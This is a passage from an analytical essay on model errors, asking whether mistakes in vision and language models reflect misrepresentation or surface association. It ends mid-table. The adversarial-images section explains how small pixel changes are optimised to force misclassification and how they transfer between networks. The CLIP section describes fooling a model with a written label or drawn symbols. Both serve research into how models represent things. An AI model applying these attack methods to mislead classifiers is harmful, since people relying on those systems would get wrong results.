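Most people would say that a cat with an elephant's skin is still a cat. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers would also classify such images by shape. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, using style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

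The networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters all over an image. One of them, ResNet-50, gave the picture of a cat with elephant skin a 64 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ResNet-50 and between 17 and 43 per cent for the other three networks.

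The networks had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which texture alone is often enough to predict the label. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to contain an outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The small-patch network reached only 10 per cent on the repainted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79 per cent, and it classified by shape in 81 per cent of the conflict cases.

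The same architecture therefore learned a different category from different pictures. This doesn't settle whether the original network misrepresented the cat. If its "elephant" state means "elephant skin", the state was correct, which is the disjunction problem again. But the shape-trained network scored 83 per cent on ordinary photographs, while the ordinary network scored only 16 per cent on the repainted ones. Whatever the ordinary network's "elephant" state stands for, it seems to depend heavily on how the surface looks.

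The conflict pictures may also exaggerate the bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covers both the object and the background, and often includes bits of outline. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have made them favour shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. With much of the texture smoothed away, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the squares, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent.

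The smoothing figure is less impressive than it looks, because by the paper's own measure this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture in place. The shuffling figure is harder to explain by texture alone, since shuffling preserves texture almost perfectly and a network that only recognised textures should have done well. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

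Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that matches the shape in 8 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same "shape bias" score as one that matches them in 80 and 20 per cent. When they let convolutional networks choose from their full list of labels instead of the experiment's 16 categories, the answers matched the shape in 4 per cent of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. About three quarters of the answers matched neither, so the networks usually weren't taking the cat for an elephant. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the texture in the background raises the shape score of an unchanged network, which shouldn't happen if the score measured how well the network represents shape.

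Newer models make this error less often. Vision-language models combine a vision encoder, which turns a picture into activations, with a language model that answers questions about it. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that these models chose the shape in 53 to 74 per cent of the conflict cases when answering multiple-choice questions. They could move this figure from 49 to 72 per cent by rewording the prompt, without much loss of accuracy. Since the pictures stayed the same, the encoder must supply information about both cues, so a texture answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to detect the shape. Ordinary vision encoders still mostly follow texture, according to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), although adding language to their training shifts them towards shape.

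### Adversarial images

A person can at least see why someone might call the cat an elephant. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered errors that look completely unmotivated. They took an image x that a classifier f labelled correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel still in the permitted range. Finding the smallest change exactly is difficult, so they minimised

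c|r| + loss(x + r, l),

which balances the size of the change against how far the classifier is from answering l. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels move.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that small, targeted changes caused misclassification in every image tested. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, labelled a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. Random noise was much less effective than targeted changes. Noise that made handwritten digits barely readable still left about half of the classifications correct, while targeted changes about a sixteenth as strong left none correct. Some altered images also misled networks with other architectures, or networks trained on different pictures. Among the digit classifiers, the share of images altered to fool one network that also misled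 another ranged from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on the pair of networks.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses the most famous case, in which an invisible change to a picture of a panda leads a network to label it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. Researchers at first suspected that such networks had learned to rely on meaningless noise in their training pictures. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea in 2019.

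Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs until a classifier mislabelled them, for example labelling a dog "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered photographs, using labels that people would call wrong. Buckner reports that this network reliably gave the right labels to ordinary photographs, though it should have learned nothing useful from the alterations if they were noise. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the features that such alterations exploit from the training pictures. Networks trained on the result were harder to mislead but also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

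Eric Wallace objected that the wrong labels came from a classifier trained on correct ones, so its knowledge could have leaked into the new network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the knowledge must have leaked through the features that the attacks insert, since nothing else in the pictures matched the labels. That seems right. The features do help to predict the label, even though people don't notice them.

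Buckner argues that a vision network's strange features may be artefacts rather than features of the things pictured, such as cats or gibbons. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the thing it records. We can work out from a lens flare in a photograph where the sun was, but there were no rings of light in the air. Buckner once lived near a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shapes he saw perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest, but they weren't part of it. A network's strange features could also be real features that most people can't see, like the contrasts in plumage that some birds can detect with their four kinds of colour receptor.

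Buckner suggests trying many different learning methods on the same data, because a pattern that they all find is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. Adversarial images transfer between networks, which is some evidence of this sort, but it would be better evidence if the networks were less alike, since similar networks can produce similar artefacts.

Whether the network misrepresents the panda depends on what its state means, as with the frog and the pellet. The state is false if it means "gibbon", but true if it means "the fine pattern common in photographs of gibbons", because the attacker put that pattern there. Calling the pattern an artefact doesn't settle which of these the state means. A cyclist who used migraines as a sign that he was in the forest would be wrong about where he was if a flickering lamp gave him one at home. A state can therefore depend on an artefact and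 still represent, or misrepresent, something outside the system.

Buckner also holds that adversarial images usually have no ground truth, because they are made only so that people and machines will classify them differently. This is convincing for patterns of coloured lines that a network labels "baseball", but less so for the panda. The camera was pointing at a panda, so if people use the network to identify animals in photographs, its answer is wrong by their standard, though not necessarily by its own.

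### Can people guess the machine's answer?

If people could tell how a network would label an adversarial image, the network's categories might be less alien than they seem. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people such images and asked them to guess the machine's label. Given a choice between the machine's label and a random one, people picked the machine's 74 per cent of the time. When they had to choose from 48 labels, 88 per cent of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. The results were similar when the researchers instead asked people what the picture was.

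Zhou and Firestone explain this by distinguishing between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody thinks it is one. A classifier has to pick a label from its list and cannot indicate that an image merely resembles a bagel. If they are right, some of these answers may not be misrepresentations, because the network may correctly register a resemblance that its output format turns into a false claim.

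In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, published in the journal eLife, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the machine on about one image. The original analysis counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one, so about 45 per cent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. Participants matched the machine on only 10 per cent of the images on average, compared with 2 per cent by chance. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on a majority of images.

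Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments to find the source of the remaining agreement. A network labelled one image containing a glowing orange curve "volcano". People are quite likely to choose "volcano" if the other options are random, but the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Agreement was about 50 per cent with random labels but 28.5 per cent with competing labels of this kind, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. People were apparently using colour and curvature to eliminate options, whereas the network had been more than 99 per cent confident with all 1,000 labels available.

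Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture, but they attributed this to the limits of human eyesight, not to a difference in how people and networks classify objects. Those limits could explain why people and networks respond differently to changes that are too small for people to see. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that eyesight can't explain every difference, because networks also make strange errors when an object's colour or pose changes, and people see those changes clearly but ignore them.

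Their criticism is persuasive about how far people and these networks agree. It has less bearing on representation, since a network could represent volcanoes through features that people would never use. Brain recordings also suggest that such features exist. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which vision models predicted neural activity in the primate brain fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' internal features poorly. Neurons from one brain predicted those from another much better than they predicted these features.

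The experiments on adversarial images used classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet-18, so they don't measure how easily the same tricks mislead the latest vision-language models.

### A written name taken for the object

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a description of each candidate, such as "a photo of an apple", and choosing the closest match. If someone sticks a paper label that reads "iPod" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod.

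In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) looked inside the network for an explanation and found single units that respond to a thing in very different forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had earlier found cells in the human brain that respond to photographs of a famous person, to drawings of her and to her written name.

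The researchers used these units to predict new errors. One unit responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. When the researchers drew dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. This is better evidence about the mechanism than the apple alone, because they predicted the error from what they already knew about the unit.

Such a unit is difficult to explain as a response to a surface feature, since a photograph of a spider and the printed word have almost nothing in common as patterns of pixels. But pictures of either are likely to have captions that mention spiders, so CLIP can do its training task well with a unit that means "something to do with spiders", which is also true of the printed word. By the standard of matching captions, even "iPod" may be a reasonable answer for the apple.

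People who see an apple labelled "iPod" also think of an iPod, but they don't conclude that the apple is one. CLIP's mistaking the apple for an iPod therefore suggests that its output doesn't distinguish between thinking of an object and judging that it is present. To show that CLIP misrepresents the apple, researchers would have to find a state that normally distinguishes real iPods from written mentions of them, and show that the label changed it.

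Written names still affected leading models in 2025, though much less. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of familiar things with a detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. Adding the word "Adidas" to the picture lowered their accuracy in counting the stripes by a further 2 to 6 percentage points.

### Counting the legs that ought to be there

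The main experiment by Vo and colleagues tested whether models' answers match what is in a picture or what such pictures usually show. The researchers gave chickens a third leg and pumas a fifth, changed the number of stars on flags, and removed rows from chessboards. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

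Every model answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17 per cent, and only 2 per cent for animals. About 76 per cent of all answers matched the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted, such as two legs for the chicken. Telling the models to rely only on the picture made little difference. GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar errors.

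The models may just count badly. Their perfect score on the unaltered pictures doesn't rule this out, because anyone who knows that chickens have two legs can answer correctly without counting. The high rate of predicted errors doesn't completely rule it out either. The researchers usually added or removed a single item, so a model that missed one thin leg on a three-legged chicken would also answer "two".

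Two further results make bad counting a less likely explanation. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the pictures, average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 76 to 35 per cent. The legs or stripes to be counted were unchanged, but there was less around them to prompt the usual answer. They also trained a linear probe on the activations of vision encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95 per cent accuracy. The activations therefore contained information about the extra leg in most cases, and that information was lost or not used later. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the language model could have used the information.

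The expected answer can also come from a pattern in the image rather than from memory. In another test, models saw new grids of dice that followed a regular pattern except in one cell. They counted the contents of that cell correctly only 22 per cent of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have continued the pattern.

Vision-language models can also report unexpected features of an image correctly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment using images in which an object's colour differed from the one language would suggest. With clear images, the models reported the colour shown 64 to 79 per cent of the time. Colour may be easier to extract than a count. Even if so, the errors on chickens and logos don't show that vision-language models generally ignore the picture.

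### Illusions in pictures that contain none

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. When a model reports that one line looks longer, it may be processing the picture somewhat as people do, or it may recognise a famous figure and repeat what people say about it. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) distinguished between these explanations by using pictures that resemble illusions but aren't. He drew Müller-Lyer figures in which one line really was much longer, and replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck.

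Ullman tested eight models on ten illusions, along with lookalikes and simplified controls. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini generally recognised the real illusions, but they also described most of the lookalikes as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt began "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the controls, which were not meant to mislead. Ullman concludes that the models' humanlike answers to the real illusions probably came from matching them to similar pictures in the training data, not from humanlike errors of perception.

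That is a strong argument for those models. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, in more detail. He drew 25 illusions in new colours, sizes and layouts, and made two more versions of each, one with the elements that cause the illusion reversed and one with them removed. Across different instructions and repeated trials, the two models gave 460,800 answers.

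When asked which line is *actually* longer, or something equivalent, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Haiku did so 13 per cent of the time, or 3 per cent when it could reason before answering. The models gave the illusory answer much more often when asked which line *looks* longer. They did so 71 to 89 per cent of the time even when the prompt had just stated that the lines were equal.

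A model might do this just because it likes the answer "top". To check, Watanabe took all the answers that named one side and calculated

D = n_illusion / (n_illusion + n_other),

the share that named the side favoured by the illusion. Reversing the figure moves the illusion to the other side, so a model that always answered "top" would score 0.5. Sonnet with reasoning scored 0.85 after the prompt had stated the truth, and a perfect 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer figure. Haiku without reasoning scored only 0.55. Sonnet's answers therefore depended on which way the arrowheads pointed and not only on which figure it was.

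Ullman's explanation still fits for other figures. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. If the notches face outwards, people no longer see a triangle, but the models reported one 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Sonnet reported a triangle more often for this version than for the real illusion. Both models also reported movement in versions of two motion illusions that look still to people.

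When a model is asked how lines look, the illusory answer may not be an error. The top line does look longer to people, and a model that has learned this can say so while correctly representing the lines as equal. Watanabe accepts that his data can't distinguish an illusion like ours from learned knowledge of how people describe such figures. Reporting a triangle when the notches face outwards is an error under either explanation, so that result is more useful for finding out what the model is doing.

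### When an error can separate the explanations

With some of the four kinds of error, it is much easier than with others to find a second picture or question for which representation and surface association predict different answers.

Adversarial images are the least helpful evidence of whether a model represents or understands what it sees. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that the errors come from the model's use of predictive features, but a system that only matches patterns would use such features too. Texture errors show which properties a learned category depends on, but not whether the network has a state that stands for elephants or only one that stands for elephant skin, because the two nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs.

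CLIP's errors are more informative. It has a unit that responds to both a spider and the word "spider", so the simplest surface-association account, in which each unit detects one visual pattern, is false. Associations learned from captions are still a good explanation, and they fit CLIP's mistake of classifying an apple as an iPod when a label reading "iPod" was stuck to it.

The errors about legs and illusions best distinguish between explanations, because researchers can compare a model's wrong answer with other evidence of what it has registered. Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer when asked for the physical fact, so its answers about appearance don't come from an inability to compare the lines. When the number of legs on the pictured chicken changes, the model still answers "two", although the encoder carries the right number. The answer evidently doesn't depend on the legs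 in the picture, which suggests that the model has learned to associate chickens with two legs. Because this association is with chickens rather than a patch of pixels, the model may well represent the bird correctly as a chicken.

The model could also have misrepresented this particular chicken as two-legged. Harding's test could help to distinguish this from an association between chickens and two legs. If editing the model's internal state towards "three legs", without altering anything about chickens, made it answer "three", that would be good evidence that it had misrepresented the bird. If the answer changed only when researchers weakened the state for "chicken", the association would be the better explanation.

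## Language model errors that follow the frequencies of the training text

The vision models that counted two legs on a three-legged chicken gave the answer that is right for nearly all chickens. Language models make similar errors with text. When the correct answer is an unusual string of words, they tend to write a more common one, even on tasks whose answers don't depend on how common a sentence is. These errors are the strongest evidence that the models only match patterns.

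### A cipher that is easier when the answer is likely

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if a model learns mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, its accuracy should depend on how common the task and the answer are. They set 11 tasks, including sorting words, counting them and reversing their order, for five models: Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, Claude 3 and two from OpenAI, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5.

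The best-known task uses a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode any message, you move each letter back 13 places. GPT-4 got 51 per cent of messages right when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It got 13 per cent right when the answer was a jumble like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In another task, GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, and its accuracy was 83 per cent for likely sentences and 2 per cent for unlikely ones.

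The models also did better on more common tasks. People often use a shift of 13 in online forums to hide the answers to puzzles, but they rarely use a shift of 12, which is no harder. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13), but fewer than 3 per cent for any other shift. All five models were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

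Someone who knew the general method for decoding would do about as well with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13, so GPT-4 was probably not using that method reliably. Unlike the trouble with "strawberry", the errors probably didn't come from the way models receive words as tokens, because all five models did well on a spelling test. Claude 3 handled some of the rare shifts well, which suggests that its method was more general.

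### How a likely answer can beat the correct one

McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule. If x is the coded message and y is a possible answer, then

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) P(y).

The first factor on the right measures how well the letters fit the answer. The second, the prior, is the probability of the answer before the model receives the letters. For a language model, the prior depends largely on how often similar text appears in the training data.

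In one test, the correct answer contained the words "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". To take invented numbers, suppose that the model's reading of the letters favours "chanted" by 20 to 1, but that the sentence with "changed" is 100 times as probable beforehand. The odds on the wrong answer are then

(1 / 20) × 100 = 5,

so it wins by 5 to 1.

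Frequency matters only because the model is unsure what the letters spell. A perfect decoder would rule out "changed" from the letters alone, whatever the prior. If a better model's reading of the letters favoured "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, the same prior would leave the correct answer ahead by 10 to 1. The effect of frequency should therefore shrink as models get better at the task. If a model cannot decode the letters at all, its answer should come almost entirely from the prior. This seems to have happened with a shift of 10, when GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be, that is the question".

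### Results from later models

Results from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, partly confirm this prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the cipher, o1's accuracy was 47 per cent for the least likely answers and 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens to work out unlikely answers.

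Task frequency affected o1 much less. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy, and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 per cent. A difference reappeared on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

Reasoning has since nearly eliminated some errors that critics once cited as proof of pattern matching. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted the letters in words correctly 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent of the time with a high level of reasoning. Both Claude models were always right in either setting.

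Unfamiliar ciphers remained a problem for some newer models. *Rashid* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 coded text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, and the model consistently guessed English. We would expect this from a model that falls back on its prior, since English is so common in training data.

Familiar riddles can have the same effect as familiar sentences. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles, so that the cowboy, for example, leaves on Monday. Nine models, all without extended reasoning, got 84.9 per cent of the original riddles right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if there were still a trick.

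Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memorisation caused many of the errors. But the drop in accuracy varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and correctly read most of the altered riddles literally. Both models learned by predicting text, so this kind of training doesn't make the error inevitable.

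Reasoning does not always prevent this kind of error. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found in *PHANTOM RECALL* that leading models solved 25 famous puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on 149 altered versions, often giving the memorised solution. Prompting the models to reason in a more structured way helped but did not close the gap. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model without reasoning answered correctly, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and gave the usual Fibonacci growth. The reasoning model had clearly processed the condition, so the error came from how it used that information.

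### What would count against representation

People rely on expectation too. McCoy and colleagues point out that people process probable sentences more easily and sometimes do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one. A proofreader may read "changed" where the page has "chanted", but nobody concludes from this that proofreaders don't represent letters. Sensitivity to frequency alone therefore doesn't show that a system has no representations.

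Fascendini and colleagues consider the related objection that it is rational to look for a trick in a question that resembles a riddle, because most riddles contain one. They reply that, whatever we call this behaviour, the models still fail to check whether the question requires a trick. That is a good reply if the issue is whether the models reason flexibly, but it doesn't show that they represent nothing about the question.

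The Bayesian explanation requires a model to have some information about the letters. "Changed" differs from "chanted" by one letter, and GPT-4 decoded the rest of the sentence correctly. Frequency alone could not explain an answer that close, though it could explain the line from *Hamlet*, which had almost nothing in common with the coded message.

A better test uses answers that are all equally rare and checks whether the model still responds to the letters. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, did this by asking GPT-4 to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. Some of the words were common, like "shrines", and some were meaningless, like "xcbrouw". GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how probable the answer was. But even with a shift of 4, which is rare online, it decoded 8 of 100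 meaningless words correctly. The chance of guessing one such word is about 1 in 8 billion, and the words are far too rare for their frequency to explain the result.

GPT-4's errors suggest that, unlike the pupil who memorised flash cards, it did more than learn pairs of letters by association. Accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered as it approached 25, even after Prabhakar and colleagues adjusted for how common each shift is. Memorised pairs give no obvious reason for this pattern, but counting does, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. Many of the wrong letters were also the ones GPT-4 would have reached by counting the right number of places in the wrong direction. Accuracy also spiked at a shift of 13, so GPT-4 seems to have combined an unreliable counting procedure with memory.

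Prabhakar and colleagues also identified where some of the errors arose. A model might correctly write the letters S, T, A and Z, and then give the final answer "STAY". With a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote all the right letters for 21 of the 100 meaningless words, but its final answer was wrong for 14 of those 21. These errors didn't come from a failure to decode the letters. The same tendency helped with common words, where GPT-4 gave the right final answer in 34 of the 74 cases in which it had written a wrong letter.

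The model's preference for likely text can therefore override correct information, but showing that the model lacked that information would take a different result. Suppose researchers changed the coded letter that distinguishes "chanted" from "changed", and the model's answer stayed the same. If probes also found nothing about that letter in the activations, and no edit to the activations corrected the answer, frequency alone would be the better explanation. If a probe instead found the correct "t", and strengthening that representation corrected the answer, the model would have represented the letter correctly but given it too little weight. If the activations represented the letter as "g", the model would have misrepresented it.

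### False beliefs copied from people

When a language model repeats a popular myth, the false answer itself is common in the training text, rather than being an unrelated common phrase that replaces a rare truth. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the first widely used test of such errors. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better on other tasks. Lin and colleagues had reason to expect this, because a larger model is better at imitating its training text, including the false parts.

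Some answers may not involve a belief. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor "a man can get". Models often answer "Gillette", probably because the question echoes the company's advertising slogan. We could test this by rewording the question. If models answered "Gillette" only when the question resembled the slogan, association would explain the answer better than an opinion about razors.

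Simple programs that compare texts also tend to rank the false answers higher. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) used a classifier that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier ranked a true TruthfulQA answer above a false one in only about 31 per cent of comparisons, apparently because the true answers are more hedged and the myths more confident. This supports the view that the pattern may come from the text, since a system can score myths higher because of how people word them, without representing what they claim.

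Training after the prediction stage makes models repeat fewer popular misconceptions, and recent models approach human accuracy on a 2025 version of TruthfulQA in which they choose between one true and one false answer. But *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that a very simple classifier could identify the true answer 68.9 per cent of the time without seeing the question. It used six surface features, such as an answer's length and its number of negative words, which are a useful clue because true answers often deny a myth. A good score on this test is therefore weaker evidence that a model has stopped copying misconceptions than it first appears.

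An error copied from the training text can still be the model's own. People also get most of their misconceptions from others, but someone who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon still represents the world falsely, and that belief should affect their answers to other questions. We could ask a model whether an astronaut on the Moon could see any building on Earth without a telescope. If it repeated the myth when asked about the wall but correctly answered no to this question, it would seem to have learned only a sentence. If it made errors that fit the myth across many questions that its training text rarely discusses, a false representation would be a better explanation.

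### Why training and grading produce invented facts

Models also state falsehoods that nobody believed before. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this should happen even if every sentence in the training data is true. They compared writing a correct sentence with recognising one.

Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training data and half are random errors. We use the language model to classify them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share that it misclassifies err_iiv (for "is it valid"), and call the probability that the model writes an error err. The main result is

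err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

The term δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution. Training to predict text tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

The proof starts from the fact that twice err_iiv is the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of valid statements that it rejects. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, it must write those errors at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution, calibration means that it gives about a tenth of its probability to rejected statements. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have at most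 |V|/|E| in total, and the rest of that tenth must go to errors.

A question about a birthday has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is about 0.005. If the model misclassified 15 per cent of the statements and δ were 0.01, it would answer wrongly at least 28 per cent of the time.

A model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues would expect a model to invent at least about 20 per cent of birthdays before any further training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a similar bound for a simpler case.

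The result doesn't depend on how the model works inside. It would also apply to a calibrated system that accurately represented everything it had read, so invented facts alone are little evidence for pattern matching over representation. The particular answers can be more informative. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A false but stable representation of the birthday should have produced the same date each time, so the model probably had no representation of it. The systematic part is which questions the model gets wrong, much as Claude's invented answers should cluster on names that only seem familiar.

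Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors survive later training because of how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake would cost 9 points, so a model that is right with probability p would expect to score

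p − 9(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 0.9. Invented answers are not inevitable, since a program could answer from a fixed database and otherwise reply "I don't know". But a model that learns from ordinary tests has an incentive to guess, and its confident tone is then poor evidence that it has a false belief.

### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, many chatbots answered that there is a seahorse emoji, which has never existed. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible explanations from the researcher Theia Vogel. The models may have copied the mistake from people, many of whom falsely remember such an emoji. Or they may have generalised from the many other sea animals that do have emojis, as people may also have done. We could separate these explanations by asking chatbots about other sea animals that have no emoji and for which nobody claims to remember one,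 since only generalisation predicts the same error there.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes another explanation. When a model tries to write the emoji, it builds an activation that combines "seahorse" with "emoji", as it would for a real emoji, but no token matches the result. If this is right, the model has a state that corresponds to no symbol in its training text. That state could be a good representation of what the user asked for, and the error would be treating it as something the model can write.

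By 2026, at least some leading models no longer made the error. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, all five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly answered that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist. The models may have become better at checking what they know, but by then people had written a good deal online about the missing emoji, so a model that followed its training text could also have given the right answer.

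## Comparing the errors of language models with those of people

Many people falsely remember a seahorse emoji, and chatbots that said one exists made the same mistake. Shared errors like this may suggest that a model reaches its answers the way people do. Psychologists have recorded for decades the errors people make on particular tasks, so researchers can check how closely a model's errors resemble them.

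### Belief bias

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. If all students read, and some people who read write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because none of the readers who write essays might be students. People often accept this argument, but they usually reject the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays". Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90 per cent of the time if the conclusion was believable.

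In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave newly written syllogisms to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5. Every model was more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. In people and in three of the models, believable conclusions distorted judgement more than unbelievable ones did. The models also tended to be less confident on the problems that people took longest to answer.

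The resemblance was weaker on the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule you need to turn over D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. The models made this mistake less often than people did, but they more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. These differences depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

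*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured belief bias in newer models with 1,280 syllogisms. The table shows the accuracy of two of these models with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
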